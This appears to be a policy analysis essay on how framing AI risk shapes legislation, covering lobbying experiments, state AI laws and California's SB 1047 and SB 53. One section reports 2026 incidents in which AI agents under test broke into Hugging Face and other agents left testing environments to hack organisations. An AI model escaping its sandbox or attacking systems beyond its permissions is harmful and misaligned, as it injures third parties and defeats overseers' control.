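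Stories may not reliably win lawmakers' attention. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five trials at Penn State with emails about substance use. Legislators clicked more when senders wrote about their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. Stories about someone else didn't help and sometimes reduced engagement. For *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023) invited 263 policymakers in northern Canada to a briefing. Of the 133 whose invitation included stories about two women, 4 attended, compared with 10 of the 130 whose invitation had no stories, though the difference could be due to chance.

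The AI think tank's stories were also about other people, but they still worked. One possible reason is that few legislators knew much about AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, so any concrete example was useful. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states with less experience of AI policy, which fits this explanation. Many states have since passed AI laws, so the same emails would probably get a weaker response today.

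### From a click to a vote

An aide may click on a fact sheet out of curiosity or to prepare an argument against it. But to vote for a bill, a legislator has to accept a particular remedy, its cost and the anger of its opponents.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures, in which lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators research on pending measures about veterans or higher education. In all four, the lobbying had no detectable effect on whether legislators cosponsored the bills or publicly supported the measures on Twitter. In the experiment on veterans' bills, however, a legislative staffer briefed other legislators with the same information, and their support rose by about 4 percentage points. The staffer result comes from one experiment with 81 legislators, but it suggests that lawmakers discount information from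 people with a cause to promote.

Constituents have a different kind of influence. Bergan estimated that constituents' emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised New Hampshire legislators' support on key votes by 20 percentage points. The emails made an argument about smoking, but they also reminded legislators who elects them. A think tank that describes AI risk well can get some offices to look at its work, but these studies give little reason to expect the description alone to win votes.

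### Disinformation, jobs and children

*Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, by Kulani Abendroth-Dias of the Geneva Graduate Institute, reports 65 interviews with AI experts and officials, followed by a survey experiment with 1,310 people in the EU and the United States. Together, the interviews and experiment covered policymakers, their advisers, technology regulators, lobbyists, academics and the general public. Each participant in the experiment read about one of three risks: disinformation, job losses or threats to children's safety online.

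Liberals supported regulation more overall, which may be why reading about disinformation or children's safety influenced their views less than conservatives'. An advocate who needs conservative votes therefore has a reason to talk about children's safety. But the result combines officials with ordinary citizens, so it doesn't show that conservative lawmakers would react the same way. They may also have firmer views by now, since AI policy is no longer as bipartisan as it first appeared. Schiff has examined this change with a survey of 129 state legislators.

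### Whether the public leads Congress

Lawmakers may adopt a frame that becomes popular with the public, even if no one emails them about it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this in Twitter messages from 2017 to 2019. The data included about 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress. Schiff used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and counted them by week.

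The main difficulty is that almost everyone talked more about AI in 2019 than in 2017, so counts of public and congressional messages would look related even if neither affected the other. Schiff therefore used a statistical model that accounts for trends and for similarity between consecutive weeks to test whether members of Congress posted unusually often in the weeks when the public did. The table gives the change in congressional messages when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not exceptional weekly increase.

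| Subject of the messages | Extra congressional messages per week | Increase over the weekly average | Chance of a result this large if there were no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 73.3% |

A link within the same week doesn't show who spoke first. Schiff also ran the test in the other direction and found that a busy week in Congress went with only 2.4% more public messages. That percentage is small partly because the public posted more than 31,000 messages about AI in an average week, while Congress posted fewer than seven, so a few more from Congress make a large percentage difference. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the public leads than it may seem.

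A second model gives better evidence of the direction of influence because it uses one week's messages to predict those of later weeks. In that model, public attention to AI predicted congressional attention, but not the reverse. The public's messages accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's messages. It also showed a link for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

Schiff concluded that the public influenced how much Congress talked about AI, but had no special influence on how much it talked about AI ethics. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The estimates for innovation and ethics in the table differ by 0.20 messages a week, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.26, by a rough calculation from the published figures, so the data are too sparse to show that Congress responded less to the public on ethics than on innovation.

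Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI messages that were about ethics rose from almost none to about half. Among members of the public tweeting with the hashtag #AI, it rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%, so the change in Congress probably came from something other than these users, such as campaigners, researchers or the news. These users are also unrepresentative of the public, and are probably more interested in technology as a business than most voters.

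Other research attributes more influence to people already engaged in politics. Schiff cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics in which the general public did not lead Congress, though more attentive groups had a modest influence. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from the research centre CSMaP at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians, with politically engaged partisans having more influence. A frame that excites a few thousand committed people may therefore influence the agenda more than one that slightly raises concern nationwide.

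### From the July break-in to September

Congress paid far more attention to AI safety in the summer and early autumn of 2026 than an email campaign could have attracted. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. On 23 July, two House members unveiled a bill to make dangerous AI systems easier to shut down. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the break-in. An independent review published on 26 August found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had left testing environments and hacked other organisations.

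On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him and estimated the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed.

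Lawmakers reacted within a day of Coxon's resignation. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and says it included lawmakers who rarely take a forceful part in AI debates. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and some Republicans joined them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded details of the break-in from OpenAI. On 15 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders, calling the incidents "warning shots" and asking them to take up AI legislation immediately.

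### Incidents, messengers or the frame

The warning of extinction was not new, which is the best reason to doubt that the frame alone caused the change. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that Coxon's thread reminded him of a podcast interview the year before, in which Elon Musk had put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 20%. So Cruz had heard much the same claim from someone far more famous before the break-in. Other AI company employees had warned about safety and received less attention.

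There is stronger evidence that the incidents shaped the legislation. In July, in addition to the bill of the 23rd, six House members proposed independent security audits of powerful AI models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists a further bill, announced on 9 September, to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in, and they had almost certainly started work on the bill before Coxon resigned on 8 September. The ten House members also dwelt on the break-in in their letter, complaining that OpenAI had been unaware of it for about a week and arguing that the country couldn't rely on companies to choose which incidents to report.

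But the break-in doesn't explain why so many lawmakers spoke up in the second week of September, some seven weeks after the first bill. The warnings fit that timing much better. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* attributes the new urgency to the industry leaders' statements. Some accounts go further and credit Coxon's resignation with the main Senate bill, which Cruz was writing with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report in which people familiar with the talks said the resignation largely motivated the bill. But Thune told Reuters in late July that he had already been working on it "for quite a while", so the resignation may have sped the bill up but can't have been its origin.

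The incidents and the warnings most likely reinforced each other. The break-in made it harder to dismiss a researcher who talked about losing control of AI, and the resignation added to the pressure on senators to speak. Some lawmakers gave both reasons. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* reports that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, who led the House letter, cited the cyberattacks and the warnings from company leaders and researchers.

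Other explanations are hard to rule out with only one case. The August review had made the break-in look worse, OpenAI came out in favour of mandatory national rules on 9 September, and an election was two months away. Press reports also quote only the lawmakers who spoke, so they don't measure how much Congress as a whole discussed the subject. Weekly counts of members' messages, like Schiff's for 2017 to 2019, would be a better test. The counts should have risen sharply in late July and stayed high if the incidents drew most of the attention, or risen sharply after 8 September if the warnings did.

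Opponents also drew arguments from who was giving the warnings. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies that wanted to slow down could do so without a government order, and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. People often trust a warning more when the speaker stands to lose by it, but a company head who gives one also invites the reply that he should deal with the problem himself.

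### Attention without a decision

Supporters of existing bills used the September warnings much as Kingdon would have expected. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the July shutdown bill, called Coxon's thread "exhibit number 739" for why Congress should pass the bill. The resignation gave him a new chance to describe the problem his existing proposal was meant to solve.

The window was short, though. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce their bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far it should go. The House then recessed until after the November election. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026),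 and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. In Kingdon's terms, AI safety was clearly among the subjects that officials took seriously, but it hadn't reached the list of those they were about to decide on.

Lawmakers hadn't settled on one description of the break-in either. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, called "Rogue AI", Hawley treated the break-in as a product failure and argued that companies should pay for the harm their agents cause, like the makers of any other faulty product. Chris Painter is the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped write the August review. He stressed how little the public knows about such incidents and asked for more disclosure. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried about critical infrastructure and said voluntary measures wouldn't protect it. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators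 Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

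## How the stated problem selects the policy tool

At the "Rogue AI" hearing, speakers who described the break-in differently also wanted different remedies. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022), the political scientist Deborah Stone tried to explain why descriptions and remedies tend to go together. She argued that people compete to have their account of a problem's cause accepted because the accepted account settles who is to blame and who should bear the cost of fixing it.

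### Four kinds of causal story

The Maricopa Community Colleges textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists Stone's four kinds of cause. An accidental cause is bad luck, such as a hurricane. An intentional cause is a person or group that knowingly did harm, such as a company that chose higher profits over controlling its pollution. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate action with an unwanted harmful side effect, often due to carelessness. A mechanical cause has no will of its own but carries out somebody's design, as a machine does.

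Suppose an employer uses a program to score recorded job interviews, and it gives black applicants lower scores. Each way of describing the problem suggests a different response.

| Cause | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | The program failed in a way nobody could have foreseen | Research, and a second interview for the applicants affected |
| Inadvertent | The vendor never compared scores by race | Tests before sale, or liability for vendors that skip them |
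| Intentional | The employer knew about the gap and kept using the program | Fines or a ban |
| Mechanical | The program copied the employer's past hiring decisions, as its designers intended | A new design, or a return to human interviewers |

As in the hospital example, the stated problem and the policy tool match only loosely, and people's policy preferences can also shape how they state the problem. A legislator who opposes compulsory testing has a reason to call the low scores an accident.

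The best evidence on how the stated problem affects the choice of policy tool for AI comes from state legislatures. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) traces five AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado from 2019 to 2022 through hearings, debates and votes. It treats the two Illinois laws as one case, for a total of four.

### Idaho drops a test for bias

Many American courts use pretrial risk assessments, which estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit another crime if released. In February 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, introduced a bill to regulate them. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have barred the state and its counties from using a tool until they had shown that it was free of bias. It would also have required them to publish a validation report and open the tool's records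 to the public.

Bias was at first a bipartisan frame. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* reported that Chaney and a Democratic senator, Cherie Buckner-Webb, were presenting the bill together. In Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019), Chaney argued that some risk-assessment programs overestimated the risk posed by African Americans.

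Jacobson and colleagues describe the committee hearing where the trouble began. Representative Hartgen disputed that the racial bias existed. Mark Manweiler, who represented Idaho's criminal defence lawyers, said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness because it favoured people with money. He called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" that would block bail reform. Chaney stressed in response that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave each factor, and closed by saying, "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box."

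The bill narrowly left the committee, and Chaney then moved an amendment that replaced its text. According to the Idaho Legislature's record, the House passed the new version 66–2, with Hartgen in favour. The Senate amended it further and passed it 33–0, and the House approved the final text 60–0.

The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019) has no test for bias, no ban on untested tools and no duty to validate them. An Idaho county can therefore use a biased tool as long as its records are open. The final text has stronger disclosure rules than the first draft, because it gives defendants a right to review the calculations behind their own scores and stops vendors from using trade secrecy to withhold a tool's records in civil as well as criminal cases.

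The original test might have been impossible to pass. It required a tool to "predict successfully at the same rate" for protected and other groups, and to have balanced errors. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 defendants in one group would commit a new crime if released, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of those who would and 20% of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 280 people correctly and 120 wrongly, so 70% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 140 correctly and 160 wrongly, so only 47% are. When the underlying rates differ, a tool that sometimes flags the wrong people can't equalize both its error rates and the share of its flags that are right. A court could have read the definition more leniently, but the drafters left a serious problem for anyone applying it.

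### Whether the new frame changed the Idaho bill

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that transparency was a more acceptable definition of the problem than fairness. The votes fit this conclusion, but the amendment changed both the bill's description and its contents, so the votes can't show which change won over someone like Hartgen. The open-records clause was already in the first draft, so the transparency frame didn't produce it, though it may have helped the clause survive when the rest of the bill didn't.

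Chaney's explanations concern the tool more than the frame. In MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*, he said the committee got "bogged down" in how to validate a lack of bias. In Chaney (2019), *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency*, he wrote that users had basically admitted the tools were likely to be biased, so the bill would have eliminated them, which he didn't want. Yet in MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, from about the same time, he said he would rather eliminate the tools than use biased ones.

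Whichever account is right, some lawmakers apparently disliked what the bias test would do. They may have rejected that tool first, and the sponsor may then have described the problem in a way that fit what was left of the bill, in which case the choice of tool determined how the problem was stated.

The bail industry also wanted the bill. Risk tools help judges release defendants without requiring bail, and bail insurers lose business when that happens. Jacobson and colleagues report that Jeff Clayton, head of the insurers' trade group, the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting and amending the bill. He told the committee that transparency was the bill's most important part, whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias. In JURIST's *The Black Box of Bail Algorithms* (2019), he argued that the use of black-box tools must end "once and for all". He still described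 the bill as requiring certification against bias ten days after the House had passed a version without that requirement.

Some legislators may also have wanted to protect bail. Chaney wrote that the state Supreme Court and a justice commission had agreed on a plan for 2020 to replace the constitutional right to bail with risk tools, and that news of the plan increased support for his bill. The bail industry's interest helps explain why the bill existed and why Republicans backed it. It explains less well why the bill lost its bias test, because that test would have hurt the insurers' rivals more than open records would.

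The bill's supporters could back it for different reasons. Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019), written for a conservative scorecard, rated the first draft favourably as a gain for government transparency. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, backed the bill out of concern about racial bias and wanted yearly validation too. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind one of the most widely used tools, also endorsed openness, to Chaney's surprise. Because the transparency frame faced little organized opposition, Idaho is an easy test of it.

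### Notice and then reporting in Illinois

Illinois treated the use of AI in job interviews as a problem of hidden technology. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Eyes on Job Interviews Prompts Law on Disclosure, Data Use* (2019) explained that applicants might assume only people would watch their recorded interviews, when software was also scoring their expressions and speech. If the harm is that applicants don't know about the software, telling them is an obvious remedy, and the state's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019 required employers to do that and to get applicants' consent.

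LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019) records that the House passed the bill 101–3, the Senate passed an amended version 58–0, and the House then approved that version 115–0. The Senate's changes weakened the bill: notice and consent no longer had to be in writing, and employers had to destroy a video only if the applicant asked (Plural Policy, 2019). TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing* reports that the bill came to the industry's attention after the first House vote. Lobbying may therefore explain the changes better than the frame does, since written notice suits a transparency frame at least as well as spoken notice.

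Mary Flowers, a Democrat, raised one of the few objections in the House, calling the practice "racist artificial intelligence". She thought the bill would give employers permission to use it and a way to avoid integrating their workforces. If the harm is discrimination, notice offers little protection, because an applicant who knows a program is biased and refuses it may lose the chance of the job.

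The Illinois General Assembly returned to the subject in *HB0053* (2021), with bias as the stated problem. The bill, which became law, required employers that rely solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview to send a state department the race and ethnicity of applicants who did and didn't get interviews, and of those hired. The department would then say whether the data showed racial bias. But the law has a large gap, since an employer can avoid reporting by having a person take some part in the decision. Jacobson and colleagues add that it had no enforcement provisions.

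Even so, some Republicans considered the bill an unacceptable burden on small businesses. Keith Wheeler, a fellow Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021) records votes of 112–5 in the House and 43–11 in the Senate. Jacobson and colleagues describe the opponents as a small block of Republicans, which fits the House better than the Senate. Republicans held only 18 of the 59 Senate seats, so 11 opposing votes would be more than half of the party's senators.

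The 2021 law supports a recurring claim in Jacobson and colleagues' account that agreement on a weak tool can hide disagreement about where it should lead. Democrats may accept notice as a first step towards stronger rules, while Republicans may accept it because it implies approval of the technology or helps fend off those rules. Both can vote for the same bill, and the disagreement appears when someone proposes the next step.

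### Insurance and facial recognition in Colorado

Colorado's 2021 law required insurers to test whether their use of data and algorithms might discriminate against protected groups, and to report the results. According to Jacobson and colleagues, legislators argued over whether racial bias in insurance was a serious problem, whether AI contributed to it, and whether the market or the government should correct it. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans opposed.

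A year later the same legislature considered facial recognition. Racial discrimination was only one of several social and ethical problems that came up. The 2022 law was stricter, at least for public bodies. It paused purchases of the technology by police and public schools, set up a working group and regulated use in the meantime. It still passed with votes from both parties, including from some Republicans who had vocally opposed the insurance bill.

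Discrimination may have divided the parties and a broader frame may have brought some of them back together, but the witnesses also changed. In 2021, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. In 2022, six academics took part, all in favour of that year's bill, and only two witnesses opposed it, from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. Police, the main users of the technology, were divided. A representative of the state's police chiefs wanted a pause on further purchases until there were rules.

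Another difference is that the insurance bill imposed costs on an established private industry, while the 2022 bill mostly restricted the government, which many Republicans are happy to do. The bills differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much the framing contributed.

Illinois and Colorado both passed laws in 2021 that named bias as the problem and made companies report on themselves. The Colorado vote split completely along party lines, yet 112 members of the Illinois House voted for their state's law. The frame and the type of tool were much the same in both states, so they probably explain less of that gap than the insurers' opposition and the wider reach of the Colorado law.

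| Law | Main frame | Tool | Final votes | What the text lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Bias, then transparency | Open records | 33–0 and 60–0 | The bias test and the ban on untested tools |
| Illinois, 2019 | Hidden use of AI | Notice and consent | 58–0 and 115–0 | Written notice and consent, automatic deletion of videos |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | 112–5 and 43–11 | Nothing central; the reporting duty survived |
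| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination | Self-testing and reporting by insurers | Party line | Insurers sought exclusions, but the study doesn't trace the text |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several social and ethical risks | A pause on purchases and interim rules | Support from both parties | The study doesn't trace the text |

### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute, which they call partisan triggers.

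- **Competing problem definitions.** Legislators tend to follow their party when a bill concerns a subject on which the parties already disagree, such as racial justice.
- **Policy tools.** A requirement that enlarges the government or burdens business can lose Republicans who accept that the problem is real.
- **Stakeholders.** Legislators take cues from who testifies. A united industry on one side and civil rights groups on the other make the familiar party positions easy to recognize.
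- **Policy subsystems.** A subsystem is the settled group of officials, interests and ideas around one field of policy, such as insurance or policing. An AI bill that joins a field can inherit its quarrels.

Since AI is used in so many fields, a sponsor often has some choice about which policy field a bill belongs to. Jacobson and colleagues call using this choice strategically "subsystem shopping". It resembles venue shopping, in which campaigners look for the committee, court or agency most likely to favour them. But a subsystem shopper changes which policy field people think the bill belongs to, and can do so without moving it to another institution.

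Idaho's bill went to the judiciary committees of both chambers. But an ACLU witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The example interested legislators who had opposed the bill. Jacobson and colleagues think it helped win support by presenting the bill as a rule on how government uses AI, rather than as a criminal justice measure. Colorado's 2022 bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as another dispute about law enforcement.

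The concept helps describe these choices, but it is easy to apply after the fact. Almost any AI bill touches two or three fields, so when a bill wins support from both parties, an analyst can always say it was placed in a favourable one. A stronger test would be to name, before the vote, the field a sponsor should choose, and then check whether bills placed there do better than similar bills placed elsewhere.

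### What 129 legislators preferred

Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed state legislators. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 and received responses from 129 offices in 44 states. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Across both parties, 65% preferred to start regulating immediately rather than wait.

The legislators disagreed about which policy tool to use. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans preferred softer oversight, such as monitoring and incentives, and 8% would have let companies regulate themselves. Support for building the government's own capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. Like the parliamentarians in the study of 33 countries described earlier, these legislators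 agreed more about the danger than about what to do.

The results are imprecise because only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part. If all of them answered the question on formal regulation, the 29-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 46 points. Fewer than 2% of those invited responded, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The survey took place almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and AI has since become a more partisan subject in both Congress and the states.

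Party differences were larger for some uses of AI than others. For police use, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28% and 31%. The idea of subsystems would predict this, since the parties already had strong views on policing and few on cars. But the survey covered different technologies, so it doesn't show that a legislator's view of the same technology changes when a sponsor connects it with another field.

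### Only bills that passed

State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson and colleagues found 19 that became law and dealt specifically with AI. Six of those imposed new regulation. They studied five of the six and left out an Alabama facial recognition law, partly because too few records were available.

Studying only enacted bills makes sense for tracking how a text changes, since those bills have full records of hearings, amendments and votes, but it is a poor basis for claims about what gets a bill passed. If dozens of transparency bills also died in committee, transparency would look much less useful than it does in Idaho. Colorado's insurance bias bill could pass on a party-line vote because Democrats controlled the legislature. A similar bill in a divided or Republican state would probably have failed and so wouldn't be in the sample.

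The cases are therefore better evidence about what bills contain than about whether they are adopted. A bill can lose a test that would bar the use of a harmful system and still keep its duty to disclose, as later bills on frontier developers also did. But the cases don't show that Idaho's bill would have failed if Chaney had kept talking about bias but removed the bias test.

### Ethics in the federal AI strategy

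A stated concern can also become popular without changing the policy tools much. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 AI strategy documents that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. He classified the problems, solutions, events and statistics they mentioned to see whether they followed a conventional innovation agenda, centred on growth and international competition, or a newer one centred on social goals and public participation.

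The documents discussed ethics strikingly often, especially in broad statements of purpose. But the events and statistics they used to explain why AI mattered were overwhelmingly economic and geopolitical. Most of the proposed solutions were familiar: research funding, access to data, a larger technical workforce and responses to military threats.

Some ethical concerns did lead to proposals, though often with a commercial purpose. The documents called for trustworthy AI partly because people would be more willing to adopt products they trusted. Privacy and transparency led to proposals more often than fairness, inequality and human rights did. Schiff suggests that officials could imagine technical fixes for privacy, while action on inequality might have been politically unacceptable in the United States. Government agencies may also have interpreted broad ethical commitments through the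 rules and tools they already had.

Schiff acknowledges that these explanations are tentative, because documents don't record why officials left something out. But the explanations fit what happened in Idaho, where legislators could open a tool's records immediately but couldn't agree on how to prove that the tool was unbiased. Ethics advocates who want more than a mention in a strategy document would probably do better to propose a workable test or rule than to describe the harm more persuasively.

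## How bills on catastrophic AI risk became disclosure laws

California's attempt to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, went much like Idaho's bill on pretrial risk tools, which lost its test for bias but kept its open-records requirement. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires them to publish how they manage the risk of disaster and to follow what they publish. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote both bills. New York and Illinois have since adopted much of SB 53's text, and Illinois has added a yearly independent audit.

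### SB 1047 and the veto

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such harm.

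Wiener had first proposed a stricter bill. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes an early version built around a "positive safety determination", meaning a reasonable belief that a model neither had nor came close to having a hazardous capability. Under the final version, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

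Supporters of SB 1047 warned of disaster while offering reassurance about the burden on companies. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), presented the bill as a way to prevent critical harms. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what large AI companies had already promised to do. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of the required safeguards as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". News coverage could make the bill sound more drastic. WFDD's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* described it in terms of legal liability and a "kill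 switch" for systems that "went rogue".

Opponents mostly argued that the bill would slow innovation. The industry was divided, but most of its largest companies opposed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautiously in favour. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto.

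In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power behind them. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science" that considered whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

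Newsom then turned to a group of experts, to be led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had a startup and had argued publicly that SB 1047 would harm American innovation (Fortune, 2024). Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024).

### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

The expert group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes its principles as "rooted in an ethos of trust but verify". Its recommendations include transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and adaptable thresholds (National Law Review, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, 2025), as well as protection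 for whistleblowers (MLex, *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy*, 2025). SB 53 took up key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The table compares SB 1047 with the final law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
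| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost, and of costly modifications of them | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties and all fines apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Weakened for smaller developers |
| Safety plan | Must show how the developer will take reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Must describe the developer's own approach to ten topics | Kept, but weakened |
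| Dangerous models | Developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such limit | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No such duty | Dropped |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Developer describes how it uses outside assessors | Dropped |
| Liability | Attorney General can seek damages, including punitive damages | Attorney General can seek only fines | Dropped |
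| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Weakened, with an emergency rule added |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harm | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents, who can recover legal fees if they win in court | Fewer people, better remedies |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
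| State oversight | A new board approves yearly rules and thresholds | A department recommends changes to definitions | Weakened |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No such duty | Dropped |
| Reports at release | Statement to the Attorney General within 30 days, assessing the critical harms the model might cause | Public report by the time of release, with summaries of risk assessments from large developers | Made public and due sooner |
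| Internal use | The same statement, within 30 days of first use beyond training and testing | Large developers send the state summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Made more frequent |
| Public computing | Plan for a public computing cluster | The same | Kept |

The most important loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was a standard that developers didn't write themselves. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a company's safety plan was inadequate. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own plan, but not for having a weak plan that covers the required topics. The developer can also change the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious company lawyer therefore has a reason to promise as little as possible. The legislature still found that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due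 care", but that finding imposes no duty.

The penalties changed almost as much. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. But SB 1047's large fines applied only if the violation had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety, while a large developer can be fined under SB 53 for failing to publish a document.

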